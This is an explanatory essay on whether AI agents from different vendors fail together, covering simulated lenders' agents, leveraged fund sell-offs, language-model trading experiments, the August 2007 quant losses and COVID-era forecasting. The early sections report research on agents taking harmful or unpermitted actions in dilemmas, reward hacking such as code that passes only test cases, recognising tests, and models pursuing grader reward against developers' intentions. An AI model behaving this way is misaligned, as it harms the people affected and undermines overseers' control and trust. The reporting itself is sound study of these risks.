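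How an agent tries to freeze the cards still matters to the lenders, because two agents with the same intention may not both succeed. An agent that froze every card at once would trigger a limit on freezes per hour. One that first changed the borrowers' records might avoid the limit but would give staff longer to notice.

Weak safeguards can make such differences irrelevant. When the simulated environment firmly rejected harmful steps, 64.1% of runs still ended in harm, compared with 98.7% when it gave only mild warnings. If two vendors' agents each misbehave in 98.7% of cases, both must misbehave together in at least 97%, however different their training. The study's dilemmas were designed to be hard to resolve, so the rates in ordinary work should be far lower.

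As with cooperation in economic games, behaviour changes between versions of a single vendor's models. In the hacking scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of Anthropic's improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

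### Similar rewards

Agents could share bad habits because their vendors reward similar things. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing a program that only works on the test cases. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes in four training games without being told to.

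Training can also spread a habit that nobody meant to reward, provided it goes along with success. Suppose that in 10% of its attempts an agent pushes ahead when it isn't sure it has permission. These attempts succeed 80% of the time, and its other attempts 50% of the time. In a simplified form of training, each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its success. The *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection, then gives the change in the habit's share of attempts:

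change = Cov(success, habit) / average success

Average success is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.027, so the share rises by 0.027 / 0.53, or about 5 percentage points, in one round. The next table continues the calculation for three vendors that use the same rewards but start with different models.

| Rounds of training | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
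|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 54% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 92% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 92% | 0% |

After ten rounds, A's and B's agents look very different, although both are changing in the same direction. C's agent never picks up the habit because it never tries it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small simulated system trained with a common reinforcement learning method. A trait that didn't affect the reward became more common when it was correlated with good answers and less common when the correlation was negative. Its frequency couldn't change if no available answer showed it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also examines how the starting model affects the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" effects.

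Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If several vendors' training applies the same pressure, their models could acquire the same trait without sharing any code or data. Vendors do share methods; for example, Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a recent recipe in which several specialist models teach a single final model, and traces it from MiMo-V2-Flash to DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models. Vendors that use this recipe may still reward different behavior, because each chooses what its specialists learn to do.

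The most general habit that training might spread is seeking reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, warns that such models may act against their developers' intentions when they expect more reward for it. *Physics of RL* offers a possible reason. In its mathematical toy model, more varied training tasks make thinking about the reward itself more likely to prevail over habits that suit particular tasks. Vendors that train on increasingly varied tasks may therefore all be making their models more reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues tested only one vendor's model.

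Even models trained on identical rewards can develop different goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a range of motivations could do equally well in training, and that there is no particular reason to expect reward-seeking over the others. One lender's agent might aim for low recorded losses and another's for its supervisors' approval. Both goals could lead to the same actions in training, but during the flood the first agent might freeze cards while the second waited for instructions.

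### Imitation of the same texts

Models can also pick up habits from another company's model when vendors train them on its outputs. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, discussed this on a podcast, Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese summary of the discussion, Schulman worries about an emerging monoculture because so many open models learn from Claude's answers and now all write like Claude.

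A model that learns from Claude's letters to borrowers may pick up its phrasing without learning when to freeze a card, so similar writing isn't evidence of similar conduct. The risk of shared misbehavior is greater if the copied material includes records of whole tasks, because the model can then learn when Claude asked for permission and when it acted without asking. The model's vendor may later add its own reinforcement learning, which could strengthen or remove that habit.

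### How far the inference holds

Agents from several vendors would probably misread the missing payments in the same way, although most of the evidence for shared mistakes comes from exam-style questions. It is much less certain that this misreading would lead them to misbehave. Mythos 5 kept attacking even after it could correctly say who would be harmed, so an agent's beliefs don't reliably predict its conduct. Agents from different vendors also misbehave at very different rates when they face the same dilemmas.

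However, models can misbehave in the same way without making the same mistakes. The hacking experiments suggest that a strong drive to finish the task may matter at least as much as any misreading, and similar rewards could give several vendors' agents the same drive. Error correlations from question-and-answer tests would not reveal it, so two models could have a low error correlation and still both freeze the cards.

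The lenders could test for both problems before a real storm. They would run each agent many times on a simulation of the flood, include a notice explaining why payments had stopped in half of the runs, and record which runs ended with frozen cards. If the agents stop freezing cards when they get the notice, they were making a mistake, and a reliable feed of outage notices would prevent most of the harm. If two agents keep freezing cards despite the notice, better information won't help, and neither agent should be allowed to freeze cards without a person's approval.

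## Shared information and feedback between many AI agents

In the flood example, all three lenders' agents saw the same missing payments. Suppose a credit bureau, which keeps records of people's debts, wrongly lists the affected borrowers as defaulters, and all three lenders buy its data. The agents may then refuse those borrowers new loans because they reasonably rely on the same false record, even if they come from different vendors, learned from different data and rarely make the same mistakes. Similarly, if all three agents use outdated house prices from before the flood, they will overvalue the same homes.

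If the bureau is wrong about 5% of borrowers and every agent believes it, all three are wrong about the same 5%. If each lender used a different bureau, and each bureau made independent errors at that rate, all three agents would be wrong about only one borrower in 8,000. Checking a second bureau would help lender A, but switching to B's model wouldn't. Tests on fixed questions can't reveal this weakness, because they compare how models answer when the information in the question is accurate.

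Agents can also fail together because each one's actions change the conditions the others face. For example, when the three lenders cut back in a struggling town, they deepen its slump. In financial markets this feedback can happen within minutes, because one agent's sale lowers the price that every other agent sees.

### One round of a price fall

Suppose ten investment funds each hold £100 million of the same shares, bought with £20 million of the fund's own money and £80 million of borrowed money. Each fund's bank lets it hold shares worth at most five times its own money, and an AI agent at each fund enforces this limit. Then bad news lowers the share price by 2%.

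1. Each fund's shares are now worth £98 million. It still owes £80 million, so its own money has shrunk to £18 million.
2. Five times £18 million is £90 million, so each agent sells £8 million of shares.
3. The ten funds together sell £80 million. If sales of that size lower the price by 1%, every fund loses another £0.9 million.
4. The limit tightens again, and each agent has to sell a further £3.6 million.

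Each round is smaller than the last, and the price settles about 3.7% below where it started. In a market with fewer buyers, where the same sales lower the price twice as much, the total fall is nearly 10%. If only one fund had held these shares with borrowed money, its first sale would have lowered the price by 0.1%.

The loop of forced sales and falling prices depends on what the funds own and how much they have borrowed. It can happen even if no agent makes a mistake, the agents come from different vendors, and none of them uses machine learning. It stops sooner if other investors buy at the lower price, so variety among traders helps only if some are willing to buy when others have to sell.

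Similar feedback loops could arise outside finance. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes one among AI agents that trade electricity, but as a scenario, not an experimental result.

### Seven models as traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied both causes in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using language models as traders. They split each trade into a response to mispricing, which pushes the price toward what the asset is worth, and whatever is left over. Suppose a share costs $100 but is worth $120, and two models each normally buy one share for every dollar of mispricing. If analysts are enthusiastic and the models buy 26 and 25 shares instead of 20, the leftovers are 6 and 5. In a large market, independent leftovers tend to cancel out, but correlated ones push the price in the same direction however many traders there are.

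Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the mispricing, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five responses per scenario, removed each model's usual response to mispricing, and correlated what remained for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, whether capability meant scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Sharing a provider didn't predict the correlation with either measure of capability (p = 0.28 and p = 0.39).

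Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated trading, but their 21 pairs of models are too few to support that. Their appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of those include only three pairs from the same company, which can't show that the provider makes no difference. The link between capability and correlation is stronger, but it also comes from only seven models, and the best of those listed, Claude Sonnet 4.6, isn't among the strongest models of late 2026. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if their underlying habits were just as similar.

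The leftovers aren't necessarily errors either. Two models that both respond sensibly to analysts' views will have correlated leftovers, because the researchers removed only the response to mispricing.

The study also estimates how much of this leftover trading would remain in the average of a large group. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and can't fall below about 0.010 for a group average, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5. The formula for the effective number of models then makes a group of any size equivalent to at most about two independent traders.

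| Models in the group | Variance of their average | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0 |

Most of the benefit of diversification therefore comes from the first few models.

### Accurate and false information in a simulated market

The team simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds to see how this affects prices. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and dropped to 90 in round 66. Some traders were language models that saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The rest were *noise traders*, who bought and sold at random. After each round the price moved in proportion to net buying divided by the number of traders, so every trade changed the conditions for the next round.

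When the information was accurate, prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced noise traders. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap because it placed the smallest orders in response to mispricing. Agreement among the traders helped here because they were all pushing the price toward the true value.

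The team then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one condition, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the models still priced the asset better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight comments said the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. Prices in this condition strayed further from the true value as the number of language models increased. With only language models trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders.

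For example, when the true value jumps to 120, the price is still near 100, so a trader with accurate information buys. An agent that believes the false commentary lowers its estimate from 120 to between 92 and 96, decides that 100 is too expensive, and sells, which pushes the price down when it should be rising. With generic commentary, every order moved the price toward the true value. With the false commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

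### Mixed vendors reading the same news

Each simulated market contained only one model family, so the simulations did not test the case that matters most for different vendors, a market where their models trade with each other. The correlations between companies' models come from the 64 separate scenarios, where no model's trade affected another's. Each market condition also had only five random seeds, or three in the commentary experiment.

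The false commentary was an unusually strong test because it came in every round and contained no dissenting views. It also told agents how to trade, which real surprises rarely do, so a model that followed it may have been obeying an instruction as much as believing a claim. The true value changed suddenly, but the agents immediately received a good estimate of the new value, which real traders wouldn't.

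Ross and colleagues do offer a theoretical argument about mixed markets. They divide the residual variance into three parts: one shared by models from the same family, one shared by all agents because of common conditions, and one specific to each agent. Mixing vendors removes only the first part from the correlation between agents. Suppose the parts are 3, 2 and 5. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families 0.2. If a false news story raises the part all agents share from 2 to 20, the correlations become 0.82 and 0.71, so mixing vendors hardly helps.

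The three model families in the simulation reacted differently to the story, whereas the argument depends on all models reacting the same way. Gemini still traded in the right direction about two thirds of the time, while Sonnet did so less than half the time. A mixed market might therefore have done less badly than one of only Sonnet agents.

In the simulation, most of the shared part came from the agents' identical starting cash and holdings rather than from news. Because they started with the same amounts, they tended to run out of money or shares at about the same time. Real firms have different portfolios, but these are sometimes similar enough to cause the same problem.

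### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of hedge funds that chose shares by mathematical rules suffered unprecedented losses at the same time. Khandani and Lo quote the chief financial officer of the bank Goldman Sachs, who described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The funds were run separately, and this happened long before language models.

These funds bought shares they expected to do well and bet against others by borrowing and selling them. To close its positions, such a fund has to sell the first group and buy back the second, so any fund with similar positions loses on both. If one of those other funds has £100 million on each side and £25 million of its own money, a 2% move against it on both sides costs it £4 million, or 16% of its own money, and may force it to close positions too.

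Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that a large investor probably had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral, and that the resulting losses put pressure on other funds with similar portfolios. In this account, the funds had similar holdings and many used borrowed money, but they need not have used the same model.

In a later paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) looked for traces of these sales by simulating portfolios built on five common measures of a share's value. They found signs that funds had been closing such positions from July until the end of the year. They also found signs in trading data of two bursts of this activity, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August.

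Khandani and Lo also simulated *market-making*, which earns small profits by buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. The simulated strategy lost heavily that week but made money before and after it. They infer that firms which normally trade this way pulled back starting on 8 August. The same sales would then have moved the price further, as in the second case of the price example.

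All this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo used simulated strategies, market transactions and hedge funds' reported returns, but not the funds' own trading records. Nobody can tell from these data who sold first or why, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions conjectures.

If this explanation is right, the losses differ from the prediction errors that most studies of AI models count. A fund could have been correct about which companies were undervalued and still lost money because other funds' sales moved prices against it. The funds misjudged how many others held the same shares and would have to sell them. Comparing the funds' holdings might have revealed the danger, but comparing their forecasts with the companies' later results wouldn't have.

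*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes correlated behaviour among agents as a new kind of systemic risk, on the grounds that correlated behaviour among people is always intentional. August 2007 is a good reason to doubt that, since firms run by people got into trouble together without planning to. AI could still make such episodes faster or more common.

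### AI traders that follow the crowd less

Some experiments suggest that AI agents would make markets calmer. Hansen and Lee (2026) reran a laboratory experiment on *herding*, which means trading the way most others have. Each trader receives a private signal that favors either buying or selling, and can see earlier trades. The AI version used 32 agents, and each agent's decision was the average response of four models: Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Claude.

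The AI agents made more rational decisions than people, relying mainly on their own signals rather than market trends. Wider use of AI in investment advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding.

Following the crowd can be profitable, though. In one version of the experiment, traders know that earlier trades very probably came from informed people, but the market maker who sets the price thinks this much less likely. The price then moves too little after each trade, so traders can gain by copying others. When told to maximise profit, the AI agents could be led to herd in such cases. Firms are likely to give their trading agents that instruction.

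This experiment is consistent with the one on false commentary. The agents with private signals behaved well because they trusted their own information, which differed from agent to agent. Trusting their own information doesn't protect agents when all of it comes from one false source. Averaging four models into each agent removed any differences between vendors, so the results don't show whether one company's agents would herd more than another's.

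*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) included markets that mixed different models. Prices generally stayed close to the asset's value, and the bubbles that appeared in some single-model markets were milder than those people usually produce. But the agents' final portfolio values varied less than people's do, which suggests that their strategies varied less too. Such a market may stay calm until something happens that the agents' shared strategy handles badly.

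In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents reproduced well-known habits of human investors, and this measurably affected market stability. Prompts that strengthened those habits made bubbles worse. Two firms using different vendors could therefore add to the same bubble if they gave their agents similar instructions.

*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that the average difference between agents' forecasts can hide how alike the agents become in a crisis. Suppose two agents' forecasts differ by 4 percentage points on 95 ordinary days and are identical on five days of crisis. The average difference is still 3.8 points, even though the agents don't disagree at all on the days when a market most needs buyers as well as sellers. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026)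 describe how agents' actions could become correlated even without a shared shock, if the agents defer to one another more under stress. Their model uses illustrative numbers, and neither paper shows that real agents behave this way.

### Central banks and regulators

Officials have mostly warned about what AI agents could do, because few financial firms yet let them make important decisions. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core trading or for decisions such as whom to lend to. Firms considered such systems too unpredictable and hard to interpret. The committee expected the risks to grow and warned that a firm deciding whether to use agents may ignore harm to others, such as a market more prone to sharp moves.

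By October, a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, had found that 46% of all firms surveyed used agents that could act within defined restrictions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover all kinds of work, so they don't show how many agents trade or lend.

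The Bank warned in its November assessment that when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, they could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one works as intended, much like the ten funds in the price example. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns that month about deposits, and about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data.

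A bank run shows why it can be hard to say whether agents in a feedback loop were wrong. Suppose a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to run out of cash, and thousands of customers' agents withdraw their savings within an hour. The withdrawals may then cause the bank to run out, and anyone who checked afterwards would mark the agents' prediction correct.

European Central Bank research found that firms using the same technology could be exposed to shared risks even if they use it for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a Bank of England committee member, warned that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Khandani and Lo think this supply dried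 up in August 2007.

In her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, suggests considering market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raises the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and later intervention can't remove the risk, and that regulators need to limit dependence on any single foundation model in advance. Such a limit would do little about the ten funds, whose agents could all use different models. Limits on borrowing would address that feedback loop more directly.

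A committee of British MPs called for stress tests designed specifically for AI. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank of England was working with other countries on simulations to study when AI traders herd. One such effort is *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), which the Bank for International Settlements runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The project aims to compare them with agents that follow fixed rules, find out what makes their behaviour correlated, and test whether they amplify stress.

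## What happened to separate systems when the world changed

Unlike the hedge funds that lost money in August 2007, most prediction systems can't hurt one another by trading, so an outside shock such as COVID-19 is a better test of whether they fail together. In early 2020, the pandemic changed illness, work, spending and electricity use within weeks, while many organisations relied on models trained on data from earlier years. These models were simpler than today's language models, and researchers seldom compared their errors case by case. But the records show which systems went wrong at the same time and in the same direction, and what helped.

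### One sepsis model in 24 hospitals

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts in four health systems before and after their first COVID-19 cases. The four systems were separate organisations using the same vendor's model.

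Three weeks before the first case, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the rise. Even if the model would have flagged none of the patients who stayed away, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The rest came from additional flagged patients, presumably including many with COVID-19.

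Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so those alerts may have been correct. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that lacks the staff to respond, and that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. The share of patients with alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals but varied more among the smaller ones, so hospitals using the same model didn't all get the same result.

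The alert rate was 23% five weeks after the first case and showed no sign of returning to normal. The University of Michigan turned the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

### Banks' models in the first months

For lenders, the closest evidence is a survey of 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of them (about 35%) said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (2020), Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew think the likely causes were rising unemployment and *mortgage forbearance*, in which lenders let borrowers postpone payments. They say banks also had to recalibrate traditional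 models, so a simpler model wasn't necessarily a safe backup.

The survey is weak evidence about joint failure. It didn't measure how much worse the models became or record which customers they misjudged. Most of the banks reported no harm to performance, but the survey was in August 2020, too early for many bad loans to show up. The government also fully guaranteed one large category of business loans, and those loans didn't test the banks' models because banks didn't have to assess whether the borrowers could repay.

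### Many teams forecasting one epidemic

Forecasts of the pandemic itself are a better test of separately built systems. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and individuals, and combined them into an ensemble that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published. The teams used a wide range of methods, but nearly all the teams that forecast deaths relied on reported case counts.

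Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models that forecast deaths. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from individual models, had the best overall score, with 39% less error than a baseline that assumed next week would be like this week. Each forecast came with a *95% prediction interval*, a range that should contain the actual number 95% of the time. The ensemble's intervals contained it 90% of the time.

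Forecasts of cases were much less reliable. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues examined 9.7 million of them in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024). Only seven of 22 models beat the no-change baseline for individual states. As cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the share of 95% prediction intervals that contained the actual number fell below 50%. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

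The teams also tended to err in the same direction. Most forecast too few cases when numbers were rising and too many when they were falling, and the same was true of deaths. Combining the forecasts couldn't correct this because the ensemble used the median. Its upper limit for a state was the median of the teams' upper limits, so whenever it was too low, at least half of the teams' limits were too low. In November 2020, fewer than half of the ensemble's intervals contained the actual number, even for forecasts one week ahead. Cases were rising then, so in most of these forecasts at least half of the teams had probably set their upper limits too low.

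Some of this overlap comes from overconfidence. If every team's interval is too narrow, many will miss at once even if the teams haven't misread the epidemic in the same way. But the shared direction of the errors suggests common causes too. Lopez and colleagues note that case forecasters had no clear early signal of a change in case numbers, whereas death forecasters could use rising cases as a warning. Only three of the 26 models they evaluated assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

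### Why a forecast of no change could win

The no-change baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling, which is exactly when its central forecast was bound to be wrong. It did so because its intervals were wider. Both studies scored forecasts in a way that penalises wide intervals but penalises misses much more. For a single 95% interval, the score is

score = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the actual number falls outside it

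and lower is better. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases this week and 1,500 next week.

| | No-change baseline | A team's model |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 95% interval | 400 to 1,600 | 1,100 to 1,300 |
| Distance outside | 0 | 200 |
| Score | 1,200 | 8,200 |

The team correctly expected a rise and came closer to the actual number, but its score is almost seven times as bad. The wide interval would also have been more useful to a hospital planning its beds, because it at least included the actual number.

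One entry, LNQ-ens1, did stay reliable. At every geographic scale, its 95% intervals contained the actual number at least 90% of the time, and it beat the baseline whether cases were rising, falling or changing direction. It combined three machine-learning models, and its developers adjusted the weights by hand each week. But they stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so it was not tested on the Delta or Omicron waves.

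The ensemble wasn't always the best choice for forecasting deaths either. In the week when its four-week forecasts were at their worst, 15 of 26 other models did better. But nobody could have relied on those models in advance, because the rankings changed constantly. Every model was the most accurate for at least one place and week, but only the ensemble ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time.

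People's forecasts were not consistently better than models'. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, both human forecasters and an ensemble of models predicted too few cases at first and then overshot the July 2021 peak. The 90% intervals from each contained the actual number only 69% of the time. Human judgement did better in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. As US flu hospitalisations rose and peaked between October 2022 and January 2023, an entry based on human judgement was the only one whose 95% intervals contained the actual number more than 80% of the time, but it didn't qualify for the full-season comparison.

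Australian forecasters had similar trouble with turning points. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, their ensemble tended to forecast too few cases at the start of a wave and too many at the peak. In the examples from early 2022, though, its intervals were wide enough to include the peaks.

### Electricity demand under lockdown

Electricity companies had an advantage over epidemic forecasters because they found out within a day or so how wrong their forecasts had been. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) compared a dozen ways of predicting French demand. Most were versions of a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which adds up the separate effects of temperature, the day of the week, recent demand and other factors. The table gives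 the average error as a percentage of actual demand.

| Model | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand only (ARIMA) | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Standard GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM that updates itself daily | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, told that a break had occurred | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM adjusted using Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
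| GAM that treats every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

All the models except the Saturday model predicted too much demand at first. They were not very separate, since one team built them all and most had the same GAM at their core. But *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) reports that non-GAM models trained on data from before 2020 (a linear regression, random forests and a small neural network) also performed poorly once lockdowns began.

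In the first month, the error of ARIMA, the simplest method, rose by 1.3 percentage points, while the standard GAM's rose by 3.4. But ARIMA was still less accurate than the GAM, both then and later. A backup model that loses less accuracy when conditions change can still be less accurate than the main model.

The model that adapted fastest updated itself with a *Kalman filter*, which corrects a model after each new observation. The less uncertain the current estimate is, the smaller the correction. In the simplest version, after 99 days of stable demand, the filter gives the next day a weight of only about 1%. If demand then drops by 10 gigawatts and stays there, the forecast is still 9.5 gigawatts too high after five days. But if engineers flag the break, the filter gives its old estimate only about as much weight as one day of data, and the error after five days is about 1.7 gigawatts.

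The engineers therefore contributed something that the filter lacked, the knowledge that France had gone into lockdown. The daily updates then did the rest.

### Help from Italy and from Saturdays

Italy locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues adjusted their French model to reflect how Italian demand had changed. This improved their forecasts from the first day. In the first two days, the adjusted model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the self-updating model that accounted for the break and 3,005 for the standard GAM. The advantage didn't last, because Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand.

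The Saturday model was even more useful, although it was the least accurate of all in the first month. Lockdown had made weekday demand look more like Saturday demand, but the model predicted too little demand, so its errors offset those of the other models. For example, if the other models predict 3 gigawatts too much and the Saturday model predicts 4 gigawatts too little, an average that gives the Saturday model three sevenths of the weight is exactly right.

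In the first month, the combination did better than any single model when it included the Saturday model (2.54% compared with 2.73% for the best single model), but worse without it (3.01%). The combination weighted each model based on its recent performance. Once the other models had adapted, including the Saturday model made the combined forecast slightly worse.

This is a real example of the negative dependence that Littlewood and Miller described for programs. The extra model helped because it erred in the opposite direction, and the engineers had reason to expect this when they chose it.

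### Surprises after training has ended

A language model's training data stop at a cutoff date, so every later event is new to it unless someone supplies the information. Researchers should therefore be able to test whether different vendors' models fail to predict the same events, and whether human forecasters fail less often. No published study seems to have answered both questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found strongly correlated errors among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, comes closest. It also compared the models with the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus. The crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, 0.182 for Gemini and 0.183 for GPT-4o. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Before ChatGPT's release, people on the site had also overestimated the chances of similar kinds of events, which suggests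 that the models may have learned this tendency from human writing. But that comparison covers only five categories of question.

Most of the events, which dated from 2019 to 2025, happened before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen many of the outcomes. To allow for this, the study repeated its analysis without the questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty. But this also removes real successes, which makes the models look worse. The study contrasts its error correlation of 0.77 with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the human figures come from earlier research, and a fair comparison would require people and models to answer the same questions.

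Other researchers have used cleaner designs. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared models with top forecasters on 464 Metaculus questions about events outside the training data. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) summarises several such tests. Experts beat leading models on one benchmark in 2025. On 300 questions from the Kalshi prediction market, leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than if they had always forecast the average rate.

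Newer models have beaten people in at least one contest. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models and people ranked business ventures before the results were known. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the outcome, and rankings by OpenAI's GPT-5 models correlated at 0.67 to 0.71. Rankings by three investors with business degrees correlated at 0.04 to 0.45.

Even these high scores are weak evidence about whether the vendors' models missed the same ventures. If two rankings correlate with the outcome at 0.74 and 0.70, their correlation with each other could be anything from 0.04 to 1.

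*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a further problem, which is that a model that can search the web may find the human crowd's forecast and copy it. If two vendors' models copied the same crowd, both could repeat its mistakes.

A good test would use events that happened after every model's training ended. It would collect forecasts from models and people on the same day, without showing either group the crowd's forecast. It would also need a neutral definition of a surprise. If a surprise is any event to which the human crowd gave less than a 10% chance, the crowd will have missed every one by definition, and the models can only look better.

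### Three AI services down at once

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users on the same morning. The table uses the companies' statements and status pages, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Service | Problems began | Problems ended | Company's explanation |
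|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Shortly after 9:25 | 12:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | Shortly after 9:25 | 3 hours 37 minutes later | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 10:43 | Fix at 11:17, then further errors | A routing error |

Some Gemini users also reported failed or slow responses, but Google hadn't confirmed a widespread outage when Ticong wrote.

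Ticong calculates that the three confirmed outages overlapped for 93 minutes, from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's recovery. That includes the period after OpenAI's first fix. The overlap before that fix was 34 minutes.

Walker (2026) reported that morning, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Whether this was a coincidence depends partly on how often each service has problems. If each independently had trouble on one day in 20, all three would have trouble on the same day about once in 22 years. At one day in four, which might be realistic for minor faults, this would happen about every nine weeks.

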